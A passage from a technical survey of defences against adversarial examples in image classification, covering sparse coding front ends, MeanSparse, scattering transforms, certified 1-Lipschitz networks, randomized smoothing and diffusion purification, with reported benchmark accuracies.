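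A filter that halves the effect of a perturbation can still leave a standard classifier with no accuracy under attack. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) measured the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as 49.09% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, 4.86% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. If a filter made an attack at 8/255 only as effective as one at 4/255, this model's accuracy would still be 0.0%.

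Retraining the network behind the filter could reduce even this benefit, because training can make the network rely more on the frequencies that remain. Such a filter may also do little against random noise. On images with speckle noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel, the low-pass network of Yin and colleagues had an accuracy of 75.02%, compared with 70.41% for the standard network and 91.71% for one trained with random noise. On foggy images, its accuracy was 81.91%, compared with 89.97% for the standard network.

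Removing more frequencies would weaken the attack further but would also remove information about the class. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues deleted so many of the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs that people could see almost nothing. Networks trained and tested on these images still had over 50% accuracy. The high frequencies that the defence discards therefore help a classifier recognise photographs, but attackers can also exploit them, as they can the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

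### Keeping only the largest coefficients

Unlike a low-pass filter, which keeps the same patterns for every image, sparse coding chooses them separately for each one. A signal is K-sparse in a set of patterns if it is a weighted sum of only K of them, and the weights are called coefficients. Wavelets, which are small patterns at different positions and scales, suit images with sharp edges and smooth areas because most wavelets fall on a smooth area and have coefficients near zero.

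Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, analysed a front end that computes all N coefficients of an image with N pixels, keeps the K largest in size, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the image. They assume that the clean image x is exactly K-sparse in a known orthonormal basis, which is a set of N patterns ψ₁ to ψ_N, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Their classifier is linear, with score wᵀx = Σ wᵢxᵢ, and they model its weights as independent random numbers with mean zero and average size μ. The argument then has four steps:

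1. Without the front end, the worst perturbation, ε·sign(w), changes the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, or about ε·N·μ, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues.
2. With the front end, suppose that the perturbation e is too small to change which K coefficients are largest. The clean image passes through unaltered, and of the perturbation only its projection Pe survives, where P keeps the K chosen patterns and removes the rest. The score changes by wᵀPe, which equals eᵀPw.
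3. An attacker who doesn't know about the front end still uses e = ε·sign(w). The change in the score is then about ε·K·μ, so the front end has reduced it by a factor of K/N.
4. An attacker who does know about it uses e = ε·sign(Pw) instead, which changes the score by ε·Σ|(Pw)ᵢ|. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that this is at most of order K times a power of log N, provided that Σ|ψ[i]|, the ℓ1 norm of each pattern, grows no faster than log N.

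The proof of the last step leaves the constants and the power of the logarithm open, so a direct calculation is more informative for a particular image size. If the weights follow a bell curve, the average of Σ|(Pw)ᵢ| is μ·Σ√hᵢ, where hᵢ is the sum of the squares of the K kept patterns at pixel i. The hᵢ always add up to K. If the kept patterns cover only K pixels in total, each of those pixels has hᵢ = 1 and Σ√hᵢ is K. If they cover the whole image evenly, every hᵢ is K/N and Σ√hᵢ is √(KN). The front end therefore multiplies the worst change in the score by a factor between K/N and √(K/N).

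For an MNIST digit with N = 784 pixels and K = 16, which is about 2%, the figures at ε = 0.1 are:

| Attack | Change in score |
|---|---|
| No front end | 78μ |
| Front end, attacker unaware of it | 1.6μ |
| Front end, attacker aware of it | between 1.6μ and 11μ |

Compact patterns give the better end of this range, which is why Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prefer wavelets to waves that cross the whole image. Even the worse end is a sevenfold reduction against an attacker who knows everything about the defence, and the reduction doesn't depend on hiding gradients.

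### The assumptions behind the reduction

The perturbation must not change which coefficients the front end keeps. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change a pattern's coefficient by at most ε times the pattern's ℓ1 norm. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore require the smallest kept coefficient to be larger than 2ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of any pattern in the basis. That coefficient then stays larger than the discarded ones, even if the attacker lowers it and raises one of them.

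This condition is easy to satisfy for a small wavelet. One that covers four pixels with values of ±½ has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so at ε = 0.1 the coefficient has to exceed 0.4. A sharp edge between black and white inside those four pixels gives a coefficient of 1. But a wavelet that covers 256 pixels with values of ±1/16 has an ℓ1 norm of 16, so every kept coefficient has to exceed 3.2. Many images will fail this strict test even though the same coefficients remain the largest under most perturbations. In the experiments, the sets of coefficients kept before and after an attack overlapped heavily for most images.

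The assumption that the weights are random is more doubtful. A random w points mostly outside any small set of patterns, so the projection removes most of it. But training could concentrate the weights on the patterns that images contain, and if w lay entirely within the patterns kept for some image, the front end would remove nothing useful to the attacker. Real weights lie in between. Tsipras and colleagues found that standard training on digits puts weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, and a sparse front end should remove part of that weight.

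Deep ReLU networks are only piecewise linear, so the analysis applies to small perturbations, with the local gradient in place of w. A larger perturbation can switch many units on or off at once, and the linear theory doesn't cover that case.

### Results on digits

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. At ε = 0.1, an attack reduced its accuracy from 98.64% to 0.25%. They then added a front end that kept only 2% of the wavelet coefficients and retrained the classifier on the resulting images. Accuracy under attack was then 98.37% when the attacker didn't know about the front end and 95.37% when the attacker did, which agrees well with the theory.

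They also tested a four-layer convolutional network on all ten digits, keeping 3.5% of the coefficients and using a radius of 0.2. The front end lowered clean accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97%. Their "locally linear" attack tries one step towards each wrong class and keeps the step predicted to do the most damage.

| Attack | No front end | Sparse front end |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.01% | 85.35% |
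| Locally linear, one step | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Iterative FGSM | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

For most of these adaptive attacks, the researchers tried three ways to compute a gradient through the front end and reported the most damaging result. With PGD, treating the front end as if it did nothing in the backward pass (BPDA) left accuracy at 64.62%. Projecting the gradient onto the patterns that the front end keeps for the current image left it at 65.48%. Repeatedly re-estimating which patterns the front end would keep for the attacked image lowered it to 61.04%.

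The accuracy of 61.04% is much better than the undefended network's, but it probably overstates the defence's robustness. PGD with 100 random starts lowered accuracy by only about one point more than iterative FGSM without the front end, but by 14 points more with it. When the result depends so much on the starting point, the attack is probably getting stuck, and more starts or a better gradient might find further errors.

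MNIST is also an unusually easy test, because rounding each pixel to black or white, as Schmidt and colleagues did, would undo a change of 0.2 almost everywhere. Without a comparison with rounding, it isn't clear how much the wavelets contribute. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple data and small networks, and say they eventually aim to use larger networks and more complex datasets.

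### Dictionaries with more patterns than pixels

Photographs are not very sparse in a fixed wavelet basis, because textures need many coefficients. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more patterns than a patch has pixel values, can include patterns that closely match common textures and edges, so each patch needs fewer of them.

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), from the research group that developed the wavelet front end, took this approach in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*. Their front end compares each image patch with an overcomplete dictionary, keeps the T largest coefficients and replaces each with +1 or −1 according to its sign. They train the classifier only on clean images. Keeping few coefficients limits the directions open to an attacker, as before. Rounding to ±1 is meant to stop the attacker from slightly changing the remaining coefficients.

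The rounding makes stable selection even more important. A perturbation that does not change the chosen patterns or their signs now has no effect, but one that swaps one pattern for another changes two outputs by one unit each. The wavelet front end weakens a small perturbation, whereas this one either removes it or turns it into a large change.

A larger dictionary also makes swaps easier. According to *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the stability of sparse coding depends on the dictionary's mutual coherence, which is the largest overlap (inner product) between any two of its patterns when all are scaled to length 1. If a patch matches one pattern exactly and a second pattern overlaps the first by c, an attacker can make the second the better match with a perturbation of ℓ2 length √((1 − c)/2). This length is 0.71 for patterns at right angles and 0.16 for an overlap of 0.95.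 Adding patterns makes the code sparser but usually increases the overlaps, so a designer has to balance sparsity against stability.

RobustBench can't be used to judge how well this front end works. Its CIFAR-10 table lists neither of the group's designs, and its rules exclude classifiers whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, as happens after rounding to ±1. The evidence for the dictionary version therefore comes from tests against attacks built specifically for it.

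### k-winners-take-all

A designer can also impose sparsity inside the network by replacing the usual ReLU units with a k-winners-take-all layer, which keeps its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This resembles the wavelet front end, but the layer may not keep the same activations after a small perturbation. If two activations are 1.00 and 0.99 and only one can be kept, a change of just over 0.01 turns the output from (1.00, 0) into roughly (0, 1.00).

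Because every layer has thousands of activations, such jumps occur very close to any image. The gradient is accurate only up to the next jump, so it gives PGD poor directions. An attacker can instead estimate the slope from the scores of many nearby images, or use a method that needs no gradients.

Croce and colleagues had already lowered the robust accuracy of one such network from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench also cites an adaptive attack that reduced the robust accuracy of a different k-winners-take-all network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, to 0.16%. In experiments by Amini and colleagues, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 47.77% robust accuracy under the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The training details differ, but the gap is so large that the sparse layers probably undermined adversarial training, as thermometer encoding did.

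### MeanSparse

MeanSparse adds sparsity to a network that is already robust. Amini and colleagues start with an adversarially trained network and leave its weights alone. They pass the training images through it once and record the mean m and standard deviation s of each channel, which is the set of outputs from one filter. They then insert this operation before every activation function:

output = m if |a − m| ≤ α·s, and output = a otherwise,

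where a is the incoming value and α is usually between 0.15 and 0.4. Values near the mean are the most common, so Amini and colleagues argue that small variations there tell the network little about the class, while an attacker can still exploit them.

Clean accuracy hardly changed, which supports the first half of that argument. The second half is less certain, because the operation has a jump at the edge of the flat region. In a channel with m = 0.5 and α·s = 0.1, a value of 0.59 becomes 0.50, but 0.61 stays at 0.61. A perturbation of 0.02 can therefore change the output by 0.11.

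AutoAttack gave higher robust accuracy for every leading network that Amini and colleagues modified. RobustBench later reported lower figures for two of the CIFAR-10 networks after attacking them with APGD and BPDA, and its CIFAR-100 table gives the same test for a third:

| Base network | Base, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
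| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain of one to two points became a loss. The losses of 0.4 and 0.6 points are small, but the loss of 2.1 points for the RaWideResNet suggests that the operation can do some harm. Amini and colleagues also reported gains on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12%, and against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, from 84.97% to 87.28%. Those figures were measured with AutoAttack, so they need to be checked with the same adapted test before they count as evidence of robustness.

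Amini and colleagues knew that MeanSparse masks gradients and ran two checks on a smaller network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse with α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. But the APGD attacks reduced the unmodified network's accuracy to 49.12%, so Square Attack missed many perturbations that fool the network.

The paper's adaptive attack was PGD with a penalty for changing any feature in the flat region. It left the modified network with 53.56% accuracy at α = 0.2, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified network. The penalty steers the search away from these features, although pushing one out of the flat region may be the most effective attack. BPDA makes that possible by supplying a gradient inside the region, where the true gradient is zero.

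MeanSparse also gave little robustness to a network with standard training. At a radius of 2/255 and α = 0.35, it raised accuracy from 4.86% to 14.52%, but at 4/255 accuracy was 0.03%. The modified leaderboard networks were robust because of adversarial training.

### What survives of the sparsity argument

Removing directions from the input reduces how far an ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear score, even when the attacker knows which directions remain. This benefit doesn't depend on hiding the gradient. When the set of patterns is fixed, the front end is linear, so ordinary PGD can test the benefit.

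Photographs don't share one small set of patterns, so a useful front end has to choose a different set for each image. Both k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse failed at this choice because they let a small perturbation change which values survive. The wavelet analysis does give a condition under which a small perturbation can't change the choice. For a linear classifier, a designer could check this condition on each test image and calculate the most a perturbation could change the score. That would give a certified accuracy that no later attack could lower.

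A sparse code must also keep the features that identify the class while discarding the perturbation, and this becomes harder as a network improves. A few wavelets are enough to identify a digit, but in photographs the coefficients that a sparse code would discard also carry useful information. After adversarial training, the perturbations that still succeed have a spectrum similar to that of the photographs, so filtering by frequency alone does little to separate the two.

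## Limiting a network's sensitivity by design

A sparse front end protects a classifier only if it keeps the same coefficients under attack, but limiting the network's sensitivity works without that condition. If a designer can prove that a small change to an image never changes the class scores by much, then no small perturbation, from any current or future attack, can change the predicted class when its score is well above the others.

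### A certified radius from a margin

In a network with Lipschitz constant L under the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation of length ε can reduce the margin by at most √2·L·ε, because the attacker does best to lower the leading score and raise the runner-up by L·ε/√2 each. If the margin on an image is M, the label therefore can't change as long as ε is below

R = M / (√2·L).

This is a certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that finding it takes little computation. If L is known, one run of the network gives M and therefore R. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the rule for general ℓp norms. Under ℓ∞, the √2 becomes 2.

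With M = 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.42. Multiplying every score by 10 gives M = 6 and L = 10, which leaves the radius at 0.42. A low constant is therefore easy to obtain and does not by itself make a network more robust. For example, dividing every score by 1,000 makes the scores a thousand times less sensitive, but it also shrinks the margins by the same factor and leaves every label unchanged.

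A large margin is also uninformative without a known Lipschitz constant, L. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image about 0.07 towards the decision boundary reduced the margin to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. Its nearest error was therefore more than three times as far away as the ResNet's, despite its much smaller margin.

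The bound a designer can prove on an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is usually far too large to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues' figures imply a bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000009. Designers have therefore looked for networks whose constant is small by construction.

### The scattering transform

One approach is to fix the early layers in advance and prove that they never magnify a change. Stéphane Mallat introduced such a representation, the scattering transform, in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011). Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, applied it to images. It resembles a convolutional network, but its filters are wavelets chosen by formula, and nothing in it is learned:

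1. Compare every part of the image with small striped patterns at several scales and orientations. Each pattern comes in two versions, with the stripes offset by a quarter of a cycle, which give responses a and b.
2. Replace each pair of responses with its modulus, √(a² + b²). This measures how strongly the stripes are present and ignores exactly where the light and dark ones fall.
3. Average each map of moduli over a window 2ᴶ pixels wide, so that shifting the image by much less than the window hardly changes the result.
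4. To recover detail that the averaging removed, apply steps 1 to 3 again to each map of moduli from step 2.

The output also includes a blurred copy of the image. The modulus is essential because a wavelet's responses average to zero over the image, so averaging them directly would leave nothing. Two rounds are usually enough. In a collection of object photographs, with a window eight pixels wide, the blurred copy held 76% of the energy (the sum of squares), the first round 22% and the second 1.5%.

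Bruna and Mallat wanted a representation that would tolerate small distortions, such as differences in handwriting. The Fourier transform is too sensitive to them. Stretching a pattern of 100 stripes by 1% moves it to a different frequency, so its Fourier coefficients change completely. A wavelet at that scale responds to a wide band of frequencies, so its output barely changes. At the time, classifiers using wavelet-based scattering coefficients gave state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits and textures.

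The proof that the transform doesn't magnify perturbations takes three steps:

1. Scale the filters so that, at every frequency, their squared responses add up to at most 1. The filtered maps then have no more energy in total than the input. Filtering is linear, so the same holds for the difference between two images.
2. Taking the modulus can't increase a difference, because | |a| − |b| | ≤ |a − b| for any two complex numbers.
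3. Each round outputs one part of what it receives and passes the rest to the next round. No round increases the total difference, so the whole transform S satisfies ‖S(x + δ) − S(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

### How a learned classifier undoes the guarantee

The scattering transform therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But if the classifier on top has constant K, the proven bound for the two together is K, and standard training does not limit K.

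The transform can even make a large K necessary. Suppose two images from different classes are 5 apart but differ mainly in detail that scattering discards, so their coefficients are only 0.1 apart. To separate their scores clearly, the classifier has to magnify small differences between coefficients. An attacker then needs to move the coefficients by only about 0.05. Broad changes in brightness pass through the blurred copy almost undiminished, so a perturbation not much larger than 0.05 may be enough. Shift invariance carried a similar risk in the example with the black and white dots. A front end helps only if it shrinks perturbations more than differences between classes.

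Attacks confirm that the guarantee doesn't hold for the full classifier. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) used a simple sign-gradient attack to fool a linear classifier on scattering coefficients of ImageNet photographs. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put a small convolutional network on top of a scattering transform and attacked the whole classifier on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They also tested versions that add Gaussian noise to the scattering coefficients, and a small adversarially trained network without scattering.

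| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, no noise | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering, noise of 0.10 | 56.27% | 20.74% | 39.75% |
| Scattering, noise of 0.20 | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Scattering, noise of 0.35 | 36.02% | 22.98% | 33.52% |
| Adversarial training, no scattering | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

Without noise, scattering gave no robustness at this radius. With noise, AutoAttack reduced accuracy less than PGD did, although it should be the stronger attack, so the lower PGD figure is the better measure of robustness. Su and Kempe's PGD averaged the gradient over ten noise draws at each step, and an attack with more draws might reduce accuracy further. The best noisy version has at most 24.84% robust accuracy, slightly less than the adversarially trained network's 26.18%, and its clean accuracy is 12 points lower.

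### Orthogonal layers

To keep the guarantee, a designer has to limit the learned layers too. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of at most 1, the network does too. Such networks are called 1-Lipschitz.

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can stretch a change in that input by a factor of at most W's largest singular value. Dividing W by that value gives the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, but usually shrinks changes in most other directions. If each of 32 layers shrinks the differences between classes by 10%, they end up at about 3% of their original size, and the margins shrink with them.

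An orthogonal matrix, for which WᵀW = I, avoids this because it only rotates or reflects its input and so preserves every length. Brau and colleagues group the ways of training such layers into three families:

- Add a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. This pulls W towards orthogonality without quite reaching it, so the constant isn't exactly 1.
- Compute W from unconstrained numbers by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One choice is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, a, and W is a rotation by the angle a. Training can change a freely and W remains a rotation.
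- Start with an orthogonal W and multiply it by a small rotation at each training step.

The activation functions matter too. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it maps all negative values to zero. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort small groups of activations or take absolute values, which preserves the length of the activation vector.

Convolutions are harder to constrain. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to +1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. Their network therefore has no learned spatial filters. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in various directions, and mixes them again. Over many blocks, information from distant pixels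 can still combine. This takes much less computation than earlier designs, which work with Fourier transforms of the filters. A LipNeXt with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier network with 86 million.

Limiting sensitivity by design is harder for transformers. In an attention layer, the input determines the weights that multiply the input, so sensitivity grows without limit as the input gets larger. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

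### Training for margin, and the results

In principle, constraining a network to be 1-Lipschitz does not reduce its accuracy, since dividing its scores by its Lipschitz constant satisfies the constraint without changing any predicted label. Learning large margins under the constraint is difficult. A common method subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. The loss then stays high until the correct class's original score exceeds the others by enough to certify the radius ε.

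Hu and colleagues report the best certified results so far for networks of this kind. The table compares LipNeXt with BRO, a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues that uses orthogonal convolutions. The radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm. Both networks used synthetic images in training for the two CIFAR datasets but not for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
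|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRO | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRO | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRO | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the CIFAR datasets, LipNeXt has over seven times as many weights, and its gains are mostly in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at the smallest radius. At a radius of 108/255, it leads by little more than one percentage point. When trained without synthetic images, a larger LipNeXt did worse at that radius than a smaller one (43.3% against 45.9% on CIFAR-10), which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. More data helps here, as it does in adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10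 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255. The 86-million-weight BRO network had reached 40.7% with the help of synthetic images, so the extra size gained very little at this radius. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier 1-Lipschitz network.

These figures are lower bounds only if the software computes the constants correctly. Many programs estimate a layer's largest singular value with a method that approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. An estimate 1% too low in each of 32 layers inflates the radius by 38%. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for a well-known certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST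 test images at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its certificates depend on rounding errors staying small.

### Averaging decisions over noise

Randomized smoothing limits sensitivity without constraining the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. For an image x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy x + η, where η is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value.

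The decisions of f jump at its boundaries, but their average over the noise changes gradually as x moves. The guarantee comes from asking how fast it can change. Suppose that f gives noisy copies of x the label "cat" with probability at least p, where p is above one half, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ:

1. The attack moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The label of g is safe if f still answers "cat" more than half the time around the new centre.
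2. Nothing is known about f except p, so assume the worst. The most harmful f places its errors, which have probability 1 − p, where the move raises the probability of the noise by the largest factor. These are the points furthest along the direction of δ, so the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. By Ford and colleagues' relation between noise and distance, such a boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.
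4. After the attack the boundary is ‖δ‖ closer, and the probability of "cat" is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

If the runner-up's probability is known to be at most p′, the general formula is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)),

which reduces to σ·Φ⁻¹(p) when p′ = 1 − p. Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary, whereas here it is the worst case and the guarantee covers every f. No larger radius is possible without further knowledge of f. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz guarantee, because Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

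Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run 100 noisy copies of the input through the network to guess the top class, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound on that class's probability, with 99.9% confidence. If the network labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the bound is about 0.99. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is then 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

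The number of copies needed rises steeply with the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. On a 2018 graphics card, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Labelling a picture without certifying it takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, g took 0.15 seconds, but it gave no label for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

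The base classifier must also be accurate on very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images, and later researchers instead removed the noise with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labelled the result. On 500 ImageNet test images, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results, choosing the best of several noise levels for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean | Certified |
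|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At a radius of 1, this 2019 method certified 37% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt in 2026. But LipNeXt's certificate takes one run of the network rather than 100,000, and it cannot fail because of unlucky sampling.

The proof would also work with noise added after a scattering transform. If the filters satisfy Bruna and Mallat's condition, the transform doesn't lengthen perturbations, so a radius certified for the coefficients also holds for the pixels. Su and Kempe's noisy networks could therefore be certified this way as well as attacked. With noise of 0.20 and p = 0.99, the radius would be 0.47.

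### Why the guarantee shrinks under ℓ∞

Smoothing guarantees robustness to perturbations within a Euclidean ball of radius R. An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows perturbations within a cube whose corners are ε·√d from the centre, where d is the number of input values. The cube fits inside the ball only if ε is at most R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the radius of 0.58 guarantees robustness only up to ε = 0.0105, or 2.7/255.

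Covering the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With p = 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.75, which is three quarters of the range from black to white and five times the level at which one of Ford and colleagues' networks mislabelled more than a fifth of images. For ImageNet images with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so covering 4/255 requires a radius of about 6.1. Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of images at half that radius.

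Changing the shape of the noise doesn't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of distributions that draw each pixel's noise independently and in the same way, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius falls in proportion to 1/√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. For noise spread uniformly over a cube, the radius falls faster, as 1/d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness within radius ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows with ε·√d on almost every pixel. They conclude that in large images the noise will eventually drown out the content.

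That conclusion is less certain than the theorem, because larger images can also tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that noise which makes a 56 × 56 picture unrecognisable leaves the same picture recognisable at 224 × 224. If each pixel becomes a 4 × 4 block of identical pixels, averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The certified ℓ2 radius and √d then both grow fourfold, so the ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same. Higher resolution alone therefore needn't weaken the guarantee, but it doesn't raise it to 8/255 either.

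Both theorems cover methods that assume nothing about the base classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* describes work that first reduces the dimension of the images, assuming that photographs lie on a much lower-dimensional surface, and obtains better theoretical guarantees. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) says that simply converting from ℓ2 achieves state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness. The arithmetic above suggests that this is possible only at radii well below 8/255.

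### Certified and empirical scores

Certificates for orthogonal layers also have to be converted from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, because these layers preserve ℓ2 lengths. LipNeXt's certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255, and those at 36/255 guarantee less than one brightness step. Comparisons with adversarial training therefore need to use the same norm and, as far as possible, the same radius. All four networks below classify CIFAR-10.

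| Norm and radius | Network | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Trained for provable robustness, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2024 | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| ℓ2, 127.5/255 | Adversarial training, 2019 | 90.83% | – | 70.90% |

The first network is the only one in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table with a listed certified accuracy. Its certificate comes from tracking the range of possible activations through each layer, rather than from a Lipschitz constant. Since its two scores nearly agree, the 41-point gap to the 2024 network reflects accuracy lost by training for a proof, including on clean images, more than half of which it mislabels.

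LipNeXt has almost eliminated that loss of clean accuracy, though under a different norm and at a smaller radius. Its certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. The 2019 network in the table, from Ilyas and colleagues, scored 15 points higher at a slightly larger radius and used no synthetic images. A later network had 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 radius before Amini and colleagues modified it.

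Some of this gap may exist because LipNeXt's certificates understate its robustness, since R is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at 108/255 would help show how much. If accuracy under attack were close to 55.8%, the certificates would be nearly exact and the network itself would have to improve. If it were near 80%, better proofs might recover much of the difference.

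## Models of the data as a defence

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of each class occupy a tiny part of image space. A model of that part could protect a classifier by moving a perturbed image back towards natural images before classification, or by checking how well the image fits each class and rejecting a label that doesn't fit.

Models of the data are also neural networks that learn from examples. Their structured prior comes from the designer's requirement that they represent the whole image, whereas an ordinary classifier needs to represent only the cues that separate the classes.

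### Purification with a diffusion model

Researchers call the first approach adversarial purification. Defense-GAN, which Athalye and colleagues partly defeated, was an early example. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a version called DiffPure that uses a diffusion model, the kind of generator that also supplies synthetic images for adversarial training:

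1. Rescale the image x to values between −1 and 1 and mix it with noise, x′ = √α·x + √(1−α)·η, where η is Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A setting called t* determines α, and a larger t* means more noise.
2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero in many small steps. Each step removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

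Neither network needs retraining, and the defence makes no assumption about which norm the attacker uses. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as the noise increases, which suggests that enough noise will remove the effect of a perturbation. Too much noise would also remove the content that determines the label, so they looked for an intermediate value of t*.

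On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with t* = 0.1 and a conventionally trained WideResNet-28-10 had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no outside data had 65.24% robust accuracy. DiffPure's lead was much larger against attacks that adversarial training had not covered. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, a ResNet-50 defended by DiffPure had 70.9% robust accuracy, compared with 19.2% for one trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

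### What the noise removes

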